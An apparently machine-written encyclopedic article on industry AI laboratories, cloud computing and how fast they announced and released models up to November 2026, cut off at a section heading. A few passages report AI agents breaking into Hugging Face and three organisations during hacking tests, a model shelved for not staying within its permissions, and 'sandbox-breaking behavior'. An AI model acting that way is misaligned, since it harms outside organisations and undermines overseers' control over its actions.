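# Industry AI laboratories and the pace of announced advances since the rise of cloud computing

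## How AI research moved into large company laboratories

Industry AI laboratories are research organisations that build artificial intelligence systems and either belong to large technology companies or depend on them for money and computers. The best known are Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. Those that train models at or near the highest capability of the time are usually called frontier laboratories. A model here means a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, often many billions, that a computer adjusts while it works through examples. Programmers write the procedure for adjusting the numbers but not the rules that result.

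Twenty years ago, universities and the research arms of a few computer firms published most of the notable results in AI. Companies now make most of the prominent models, and the public usually learns of an advance from a company announcement. This makes the pace of AI hard for outsiders to judge, because the number of announcements, how well models do on tests, and the effect of AI on ordinary work can each change at a different rate.

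### Rented computing

Cloud computing means renting processors and storage over the internet from a company that owns the buildings and machines. There is no agreed date for when it began. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Amazon Web Services*, a private precursor of Amazon's service had a few customers in 2005, and one of its components dated from 2004. Amazon Web Services (AWS) begins its own history, *our origins*, in the spring of 2006, when it started renting out storage. August 2006 is the more useful marker for AI, because that is when Amazon opened a trial of its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rented out computing itself.

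AWS (2006) promised customers new servers within minutes and capacity they could add or drop as their needs changed. According to kinlane's *History of APIs* (2011), customers paid only for the hours their servers ran, and for three years they had to order servers through a program because Amazon had no web page for ordering them. In October 2007 Amazon opened the trial to any developer. Internet News' *Amazon Opens Up 'Cloud' Computing Beta* (2007) described the service as meant for businesses of all sizes that wanted to put up "Web 2.0 sites" quickly.

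Cloud computing was not immediately valuable for AI. Neural networks, the kind of model behind nearly all recent advances, need a huge number of multiplications. Graphics processors (GPUs), which chip makers designed for video games, can do many of these at once. Amazon began renting out servers with GPUs in November 2010. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a program that recognises objects in photographs, in under a week on two gaming GPUs, without using the cloud. AlexNet's results won most researchers over to neural networks, and Google hired all three researchers the next year.

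Renting let a group with money but no data centre run thousands of processors for a few weeks and then stop paying for them. OpenAI's tax filing for 2017 shows about $7.9 million spent on cloud computing, roughly a quarter of its expenses that year. For the largest systems, though, the difference between renting a data centre and building one has narrowed. In 2020 Microsoft described a machine in its cloud with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs, which it had built for OpenAI alone, although OpenAI did not own it.

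### The laboratories and their backers

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 to make a general-purpose AI. They started with old video games. The company soon needed a rich backer to pay for salaries and computing. Facebook, among others, courted it, and in January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. Google already had a neural-network group, Google Brain, whose researchers helped to invent the transformer in 2017, the design behind most language models since. The two groups stayed separate until April 2023, when Google, under pressure from ChatGPT, merged them into Google DeepMind. The merger ended a years-long effort by DeepMind's leaders to win more independence from Google.

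OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers. It still needed a way to pay for computing, and in 2019 it set up a commercial arm with a cap on investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Under the deal, Microsoft's Azure became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft became its preferred partner for selling the results.

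That exclusivity has since ended. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), a Japanese weekly newsletter, reported that by November 2026 OpenAI was selling the business version of ChatGPT through Amazon's online software marketplace. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape, also mentions an October agreement to sell OpenAI's models through Google Cloud.

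Anthropic split off from OpenAI in 2021. According to *Heiliger Dankgesang*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional whose author warns that he is simplifying, Anthropic's founders were OpenAI employees who had become dissatisfied with, among other things, the safety culture there. The essay also treats the frontier laboratory as a new kind of institution that is still changing, and Anthropic's finances support this view. Google had a stake by early 2023 and promised up to $2 billion that October. Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023 and the same amount again in 2024, while Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider and agreed to train models on Amazon's chips.

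In November 2026 Anthropic listed on the stock market at $83 a share. The offering came to about $93.5 billion, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), and Anthropic sold roughly another $26 billion in shares privately to seven companies. These included Google, Microsoft and the chip firms Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all of which supply Anthropic.

These deals gave the laboratories computing capacity and engineers who knew how to make ten thousand processors work as one. The cloud companies gained a customer big enough to justify new data centres, a product to resell to their other customers, and a demanding user for their own chips. A laboratory spends part of an investment on the investor's cloud, so the announced sum overstates what is left for anything else. Google Cloud grew 103% in the third quarter of 2026, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026), though that figure does not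 separate AI laboratories from banks and retailers.

Google can pay for AI out of its advertising revenue, while OpenAI had committed tens of billions of dollars to computing without having made a profit, as Malay Mail's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025) noted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a television interview that week that revenue would not grow without the computers. OpenAI therefore needs investors and customers to keep believing in its next model, which gives it a motive to announce advances often.

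Company research laboratories are much older than the AI laboratories. AT&T set up Bell Labs in 1925 and paid for it with profits from its telephone monopoly, much as Google pays for DeepMind with profits from search. Bell's researchers had the transistor working in December 1947, and the company announced it the following June. An antitrust settlement in 1956 required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge and confined it largely to the regulated telephone business, so a good part of the profit from the transistor went to other firms. No comparable settlement binds the AI laboratories, which sell the technology they research and have become more guarded about it. OpenAI described GPT-3's size and training data in some detail in its 2020 paper, but withheld the size, data and computing used for GPT-4 in its 2023 report, citing competition as well as safety.

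### Training and testing a model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. For language models built on the transformer, a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a language model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the network uses about two operations per parameter to process the text, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to change each parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3.15 × 10²³ operations. A single processor performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need a hundred years, while ten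 thousand working in perfect coordination would need less than four days. Real runs are well short of perfectly coordinated, so a research group without access to thousands of processors cannot train the most advanced models. The computation used in the largest runs has grown several-fold a year since GPT-3.

Most of this computing has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model reads a vast amount of text and at each point assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Researchers score it by the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss for that token is 0.69; at one in ten it is 2.30, so a lower loss means better prediction. The loss falls smoothly as compute grows, which makes it convenient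 for forecasting, although it doesn't directly measure what customers want from a model.

A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing a text but unreliable at answering questions, so laboratories train it further. People write sample answers and rank the model's own attempts, and the laboratory then uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to make the kind of answer people preferred more likely. ChatGPT was trained this way. Since 2024, laboratories have put increasing effort into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, especially in mathematics and programming. This work has produced reasoning models, which write out long workings before they reply. These models use more computing to answer each question, so training compute no longer accounts for all the computation behind a result.

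Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and researchers can no longer use it to tell those models apart. The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during the test, which determines what tools the model has, how much information it can keep and how many attempts it gets.

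Two claims from November 2026 show how much benchmark comparisons can depend on test conditions. Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, compared with 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. FORSMILE noted that Fable's score came from one particular effort setting. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and claimed that it led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work. That comparison excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable.

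According to FORSMILE, OpenAI also claimed to have done it at 5% of its rival's cost, although the two companies charge the same price per token. The new model may be cheaper partly because it writes less, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results with fewer output tokens. CoinGape reports the same comparison differently, describing Astra as "5% less expensive per task", which would make it only slightly cheaper than its rival. FORSMILE is probably right, because it quotes the phrase from OpenAI's announcement.

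### Announcements from 2013 to November 2026

Until about 2020 a typical announcement was a scientific paper or a public contest. Since ChatGPT it has more often been a product launch, and these launches tend to come close together. *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup by the technology blog TecAdmin, lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November. Companies may sometimes be responding to rivals' launches, though OpenAI has denied doing so. In December 2025 its head of applications, Fidji Simo, confirmed an internal "red alert" about Google's progress but told reporters that it had not sped up the release of new models.

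A single launch can include different kinds of claims. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a price cut, solutions to two problems in black hole physics, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the model is said to have produced in 30 hours. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, and left users to decide whether this model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's own scale of cybersecurity risk, as Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported.

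| Date | Laboratory | Announcement | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | DeepMind | Atari player | One learning method mastered several video games from the pixels on the screen and the score |
| March 2016 | Google DeepMind | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | Picked up new language tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
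| November 2020 | DeepMind | AlphaFold 2 | Predicted the shapes of proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Brought a language model to the general public as a free chat service |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Accepted images as well as text, with much higher scores on professional exams |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | First of the reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering |
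| July 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Mathematical Olympiad results | Each company's model solved five of the six problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | First public model of the class that Anthropic had kept for selected partners |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Stronger at software engineering and computer use; first "Critical" cybersecurity rating (Android Authority) |
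| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Output up to 30% faster at a lower price, by the company's account (Anthropic) |
| 10–18 November 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | Three models at different prices, completing the Gemini 4 range (TecAdmin) |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Lower prices for the flagship, and a cheaper companion for everyday work (TecAdmin) |

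The rows represent advances of different sizes. AlphaGo came out of its own research programme, while GPT-6.2 was an update to a model released eleven weeks earlier. The older advances have also had years to prove important, and some of the recent ones may look minor by 2030.

### From a result to an outside check

An advance can pass through four steps, and the date that a writer gives it depends on which one the writer picks.

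1. **The result.** A training run finishes, or a test inside the laboratory shows something new. Outsiders seldom learn when this happened. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and DeepMind kept the news until January 2016.
2. **The announcement.** The laboratory publishes a paper, a blog post or a set of scores. Readers have only its word for them at this stage, unless somebody else took part in the test.
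3. **The release.** People outside the laboratory can use the model, either as a paid service or by downloading it.
4. **The outside check.** Someone who does not work for the laboratory tests the claim.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were both available on the day they were announced, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 with scores on three cyber-defence benchmarks, but at first let only selected cyber defenders use it. FORSMILE could find no independent reproduction of the scores that week. Google released the model generally thirteen days later.

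A release can also stay partial for much longer, leaving most people unable to use a model that has been announced. When Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it routed most questions about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology to an older model. A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Mythos 5 (MacRumors, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*, 2026). OpenAI has likewise limited a model called GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*).

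Outside organisations sometimes check a model before its release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did so for the model behind Fable 5.2, as did METR and Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A check of one claim may not test another. Artificial Analysis, which runs many models through the same tests, scored Fable 5.2 at 65 on its index, above Gemini 4 Carbon, PYMNTS reported. The score is useful for choosing a model but does not show whether the black-hole results are correct.

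AlphaFold 2 shows how far apart a result, its announcement and its release can be. In the summer of 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest whose organisers hand out protein sequences and withhold the measured structures until the predictions are in. The organisers' assessment and DeepMind's announcement both came on 30 November, so the announced result had already been checked independently. DeepMind published the code on 15 July 2021, 227 days after the announcement and about a year after the program had made its predictions. AlphaFold 2 therefore appears under 2020 in a chronology of announcements, but under 2021 in a chronology of what biologists could run for themselves. GPT-6.2 was released on the day it was announced, so measuring progress by release dates alone would show a speed-up between the two that partly reflects how companies now publish.

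## Counting models, papers and releases

### Who makes the notable models

The best-known count of AI models appears in the AI Index, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies alone made 87 of them, universities alone made one, companies and universities together made five, and other organisations made two.

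OpenAI had 19 models on the list, Google 12 (counting DeepMind's), the Chinese company Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together made 38 of the 95, or 40%. Chinese developers, including Alibaba, made 30. Over the whole period since 2014, Google leads with 191 models, followed by Meta with 86 and OpenAI with 59. Anthropic, which is much younger, has 13, half as many as Stanford.

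Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compiles the database behind these figures by hand. It adds a model if the model set a new best result, was historically important, or is heavily cited by other researchers. HAI warns that the database is not a census. Setting a record usually takes a lot of computing power, so the list favours the groups that have the most. A university group that came close to a record with a hundredth of the computing power could be left out, even though its work was useful.

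The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, comes close to this case. It had only one model on the 2025 list, but Stanford HAI reports that its OLMo 3.1 Think matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly through careful selection of the training text. "Matched" overstates the result on at least one test. A chart in the web version of HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) puts OLMo 3 at 78.1% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and every other model above 91%.

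Citations take years to build up, so a new model can hardly qualify by them. Models from the most recent year therefore qualify mainly by setting benchmark records, which companies are well placed to do and quick to publish. Industry's 92% share for 2025 may fall slightly as university papers gather citations, but it would take a great many such papers to lower it much.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) selected, from 650 notable models, those in the top quarter for training compute among models of their own time. About 65% of these came from universities in the early 2010s, and about 10% did by the early 2020s. General growth in computing can't explain the fall, because each model was compared only with others from the same period. Universities lost ground to companies, which made 81% of the most compute-heavy models in 2022 without outside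 partners.

The gap was widest for models pretrained on raw text or images. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The largest such model from an academically led team, ProtT5-XXL, ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and used less than 1% of the computing used for the largest company model.

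For ordinary research the difference was smaller. Besiroglu and colleagues also collected the hardware reported in 2,333 papers at NeurIPS 2021, a major AI conference. On average, teams with company researchers had hardware about five times as powerful as that of teams without them, and around 30% of the company teams had more powerful hardware than any university team. Many other company papers described experiments that a university could have run.

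Much of this compute divide comes from money, from the engineers who keep large clusters running, and from the cheap or free access that cloud companies give their own researchers. But Besiroglu and colleagues add that university researchers study a wider range of questions, many of which need little computing. Some of the divide therefore reflects what researchers choose to study, and a bigger budget would not remove all of it.

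### Where the ideas come from

A company can train most of the leading models using other people's ideas. To study this, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, compared conference papers from 1995 to 2020 according to who wrote them. Company teams had more influence. Their papers from 2015 were about 74% more likely than university papers to be among the most-cited 10% five years later. In a separate set of 173 well-known models, universities made most of the record-setting ones around 2012, but in 2022 companies made 25 and universities made two.

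University teams scored higher on novelty. The study measured novelty from reference lists, assuming that a paper with a new idea will cite works that other papers seldom cite together. In 2020 the median university paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper. The measure is rough, because an unusual reference list can also result from muddled thinking. The 2017 paper on the transformer mostly cites predictable work on translation and language, so it might well score low.

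Older breakthroughs in neural networks came largely from universities. Liang and colleagues mention the perceptron, an early neural network built at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. They also mention backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust each number in a network, which came from the University of California, San Diego and Carnegie Mellon. Their examples from about 2015 onward are mostly from companies: Microsoft's image-recognition network ResNet, then Google's transformer and BERT, then OpenAI's GPT series.

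Companies have originated ideas as well as scaled them up, and the transformer involved both. It built on attention, a technique that researchers in Bremen and Montreal published in 2014. Google's researchers made attention the basis of a whole network and trained their first versions on one machine with eight GPUs, which many universities could have afforded. OpenAI then spent three years scaling up Google's published design to produce GPT-3, at a cost no university could have paid.

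Researchers also move between universities and companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites earlier research in which 70% of new AI PhDs went straight to companies, so an idea that a company publishes may have started in a thesis. In Houssard's own study of about 9,000 papers with public code, purely academic papers still make up most of the literature, but teams that mix university and company researchers do better with both their papers and their code, and tend to study the same questions as companies. Liang and colleagues also found that mixed teams were cited the most, but the advantage disappeared once they allowed for team size and field.

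On this evidence, universities supplied most of the ideas until about 2012, and companies have since supplied some of the important ones and done nearly all of the large-scale work. It is harder to say who supplies the ideas now, because the papers that Liang and colleagues studied stop in 2020 and Houssard looked only at work with public code.

### What developers no longer disclose

In 2020 about half of notable models came with open training code. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for four. They offered access to 45 of the models through an API, which lets a customer's program send requests to a model on the developer's computers. API access allows outsiders to test what a model does, but not to retrain it or check how it was made.

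OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped publishing the parameter count, amount of training data and training time for several of their largest models. This distorts the statistics. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the companies most likely to have passed that level no longer report theirs.

Epoch therefore estimates training compute indirectly. It multiplies the hardware's computing capacity by the time it was in use, or counts operations from the model's size and data, much as in the 6ND rule. Where it lacks the figures for either method, it may estimate compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute it knows. Estimates based on scores cannot be used to test whether more compute still produces better scores, because the method relies on that relationship.

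Openly released models used to give universities a way around the compute divide. After Google released BERT in 2018, researchers anywhere could download it and study how it worked. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers doing this more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Academics can send questions to GPT-6 Astra, but they can't examine its internals as they did with BERT.

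### How often OpenAI and Anthropic release models

In September 2026 an animated chart of model releases drew nearly a million views on X. According to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元, the chart put the combined pace of OpenAI and Anthropic at one model every 73 days in 2023 and one every 18 days in 2026, which would be a fourfold speed-up in three years.

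The claim's arithmetic is correct. Counting five models in 2023 gives exactly one every 73 days. GPT-4 and the first Claude both appeared on 14 March, Claude 2 on 11 July, GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November and Claude 2.1 on 21 November. The gaps between them were 0, 119, 118 and 15 days, so none was close to 73. For 2026, 新智元 itself counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in the 265 days to 22 September, or one every 19 days.

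It is less reliable as a measure of pace, since both companies now sell several ranges of models at once. Anthropic's Opus range is the easiest to follow over time. Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025 and Opus 4.6, three versions later, on 5 February 2026, an average of 86 days between versions. Opus 4.8 came out two versions after that, on 28 May, an average of 56 days. Opus 5 followed after 57 days and Opus 5.5 after another 60. The interval between versions is about a third shorter than it was before February, but has hardly changed since then.

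In 2026 Anthropic started a second range above Opus. It released Claude Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 in November, all of which count as flagships. Mark Sullivan of the American magazine Fast Company found the same pattern in the release dates, in an article that appeared in Arabic as *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026). Anthropic released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of the year and every 26 days in the second, while the time between wholly new flagships barely changed at either company. Many of the extra releases were repackaged versions of older flagships, often at a new price.

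Sullivan's figures for OpenAI show the opposite trend, with the average gap between launches rising from 46 days to 51. The 51 seems to run from GPT-5.5 on 23 April to GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, which is 152 days with three launches. But all three launches fell after 1 July. Counting from that date gives three launches in 84 days, or one every 28, which would suggest that OpenAI had sped up a great deal. With so few releases in half a year, the choice of starting date can determine whether the pace appears to rise or fall.

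Counting only OpenAI's best model at each step gives a steadier series. GPT-5.3-Codex came out on 5 February 2026, followed by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and, on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra. The five intervals total 285 days, an average of 57. In 2023, 237 days passed between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. By this count OpenAI is about four times as fast as it was in 2023, although a single interval is weak evidence for that year's pace and an update like GPT-6.2 is a less significant release than GPT-4.

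Other writers' counts are much broader. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, lists 44 major models from four companies between January and 18 November 2026: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and seven from Meta. (The chart on X also shows 44 models, but from two companies over nearly four years.) In *Model release exhaustion*, the investor Tunguz counts about 20 releases a month from the major laboratories. The Korean journalist Gong, in *2개월이면 새 AI 모델 ‘뚝딱’...가속도 붙는 AI 경쟁*, counts three new models each from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, then six from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic in 2025.

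| What the count includes | Period | Models | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, main models (chart on X, reported by 新智元) | 2023 | 5 | 73 days |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, new models (Gong) | 2024 | 6 | 61 days |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, new models (Gong) | 2025 | 13 | 28 days |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, flagships (新智元) | to 22 September 2026 | 14 | 19 days |
| Anthropic's Opus range only | 5 February to 22 September 2026 | 4 after the first | 57 days |
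| OpenAI's best model only | 5 February to 17 November 2026 | 5 after the first | 57 days |
| Four companies, small models included (Amar Ujala) | to 18 November 2026 | 44 | 7 days |
| All major laboratories (Tunguz) | since November 2025 | about 20 a month | 1.5 days |

Small models make up much of Amar Ujala's count of 44. Google's 11 include six from its cheaper Flash and Flash-Lite ranges. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and the newspaper counts each separately. Grouping models by version number reduces OpenAI's total from 14 to seven and Google's from 11 to six. The newspaper's list includes ten or eleven OpenAI models by late September, while 新智元 and Sullivan count six.

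Emad Mostaque, the founder of the AI company Stability AI, shared the chart and predicted a new model every day by early 2027. The chart doesn't support this. The interval between new models fell from 73 days to 18 in about three years, halving roughly every year and a half. At that rate, it would need four more halvings to reach one day, which would take until about 2032. By Tunguz's definition, however, new models already appear almost daily, so Mostaque's prediction can't be tested without an agreed definition.

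### Why the AI Index shows a decline

HAI's list of notable models shrank over the same years, from 119 models for 2023 to 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. By Gong's count, however, OpenAI and Anthropic together more than doubled their releases in 2025.

Epoch does not seem to have a higher bar than journalists do. It credits OpenAI with 19 notable models in 2025, while Gong counts six. For OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta together, the AI Index counts 41 models in 2025, close to the 44 that Amar Ujala presented as a sign of an accelerating race in 2026. The two counts use different rules, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but 44 models from these four companies is clearly not extraordinary.

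A worldwide list of models can also get shorter while two companies on it release more. Epoch's list covers hundreds of possible developers and many kinds of model besides chatbots, so its total falls if universities and smaller firms drop out faster than OpenAI adds new versions.

The most recent dip is probably mainly due to models that Epoch had not yet added to its database. Epoch keeps adding older models, and HAI used a copy from 12 February 2026, six weeks after the end of 2025. For 2024, HAI's 2025 edition counted 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe, or 58 in all. The 2026 edition counts 98 worldwide for the same year. Developers elsewhere make few notable models, so Epoch must have added most of the extra models after HAI's earlier count.

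The 2025 counts may already be growing in the same way. The report gives the United States 50 notable models and China 30, while Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gives them 59 and 35. The page doesn't explain the difference, but using a later copy of the database would account for it. An extra 14 models would more than offset the fall of three. The earlier drop, from 119 to 98, may be real, because it is larger and there has been more time to add missing models.

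Even if the drop is real, progress may not have slowed. HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Developers could be putting far more computing into each model or using it to answer customers' questions, and neither would increase the number of models.

The relation between releases and progress is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose a laboratory's best model improves by 20 points a year on some test, at a steady rate. If the laboratory releases four models a year, each one is 5 points better than the last and customers wait 91 days between them. If it releases 20, each is 1 point better and the wait is 18 days. The release interval is five times shorter and the yearly improvement is exactly the same:

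yearly improvement = releases per year × average improvement per release

Customers gain something from frequent releases. With four releases a year, the public model is on average about 46 days, or 2.5 points, behind the laboratory's best. With 20 a year, it is nine days, or half a point, behind. Moving from four releases a year to 20 therefore gives customers a one-time gain of 2 points. During the switch, outsiders who track public models would see faster progress that had nothing to do with research, and afterwards the old rate would return.

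Releases vary in how much they improve on earlier models. Tunguz finds that large gains on the Artificial Analysis index, of three to five points, come about once a quarter, with smaller gains in between. Noah Faro, the technical head of an AI finance start-up, made a similar distinction in a CNBC report, which IT之家 relayed in Chinese in *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI had all released models in the first three days of September, and Faro considered most of them point updates to existing models, with GPT-6 Astra as the exception. He thought only two recent models had really changed the industry, Fable 5 in June and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July.

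### Models that companies hold back or time

Companies often time their releases with rivals in mind. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within an hour of each other, according to IBM's *A tale of two models, and the larger story for enterprise AI*. Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that the crowded week in September was no coincidence. Sam Altman attributed the crowding partly to everyone having just come back from their summer holidays.

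Safety problems can also delay work on new models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused part of the reinforcement learning for its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during its own tests, disclosed on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

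These pauses left no gap in the release dates. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after disclosing its pause, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its large training run, then three more models that month. Presumably both companies had trained most of what they were releasing before they paused, so a count of releases would have shown the pace rising while training slowed.

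A gap did appear in the autumn. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Amar Ujala's list therefore includes GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra but no GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers waited 75 days for the next Astra. OpenAI's average interval between best models in 2026 was 57 days, and would have been 48 if the October model had come out.

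Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought in August that releases were slowing down markedly. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, he argued that OpenAI was late with its next generation, that Anthropic had not released a model that finished training in February, and that both were trying to reassure regulators. Five weeks later, people were sharing the chart that showed releases speeding up. Patel and the chart's author could both have been partly right, because a laboratory can release versions of its ordinary models more often while withholding its strongest one. Patel also believed that the laboratories were using their unreleased models to build the next ones, and that the gap between private and public models was growing. Outsiders can't measure that gap from release dates.

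Counts of releases also leave out withdrawals. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026) mentions that Claude Fable 5 was off the market for a time after its June launch and had returned by July. By 新智元's count, OpenAI issued nine retirement notices for models or features in the first nine months of 2026. GPT-5.5 was due to leave ChatGPT on 14 October, 174 days after its release.

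### How long customers stay with a model

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, can track how quickly software developers switch AI models because its AI Gateway gives them a single connection to the models of many laboratories. Vercel reported in November 2026 that a typical model reaches its peak use within a month of release and has a "half-life" of about six weeks. More than half of the requests to language models went to models less than two months old, up from under three in ten earlier, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Within a month of a model's peak, three out of four teams that had used it had switched. Most of them went to a newer model, and six in ten changed laboratory.

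If use kept halving every six weeks, a model would have a quarter of its peak use after 12 weeks and about 5% after six months. Not every model loses use that quickly. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) lists the paid models that the most teams were using. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model that Anthropic had released a year earlier, was third, with 20% of teams using it.

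Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that the heaviest users spread their work over more than 30 models on average. Clubic points out that AI Gateway's users are not the whole market, and that they have chosen a tool whose main attraction is easy switching between models. A hospital or bank that has spent months getting one model approved will behave differently, as will the millions of people who use whatever model ChatGPT gives them.

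The mix of customers on the gateway also seems to shift quickly. According to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, Anthropic took 64% of all spending in August, but its share was about 32% by the November report. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rose from 13% of tokens in April to 56% in August. With changes that large in a few months, customers arriving and leaving may account for some of the measured half-life.

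Developers often switch models to save money. Fable 5's share of spending on the gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, after Anthropic released Opus 5 at about half the price per token. Fable 5 was still as capable as before, but nine out of ten teams that had used it cut back, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. A laboratory that released cheaper versions more often could therefore shorten the half-life of its models without making any of them better.

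Most demand is also for models below the state of the art. According to Tunguz, they receive 84% of tokens on OpenRouter, another service that connects developers to many laboratories. The six models that handle most of that traffic deliver about 77% of the performance of the best models and cost 2.5% as much as Claude Fable 5.

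## Tests run across many models

Release dates do not show how much better each new model is. Measuring that requires giving old and new models the same tests, and two organisations outside the laboratories do this often enough to calculate a rate of progress. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, estimates how long a task each model can handle. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

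### METR's time horizon

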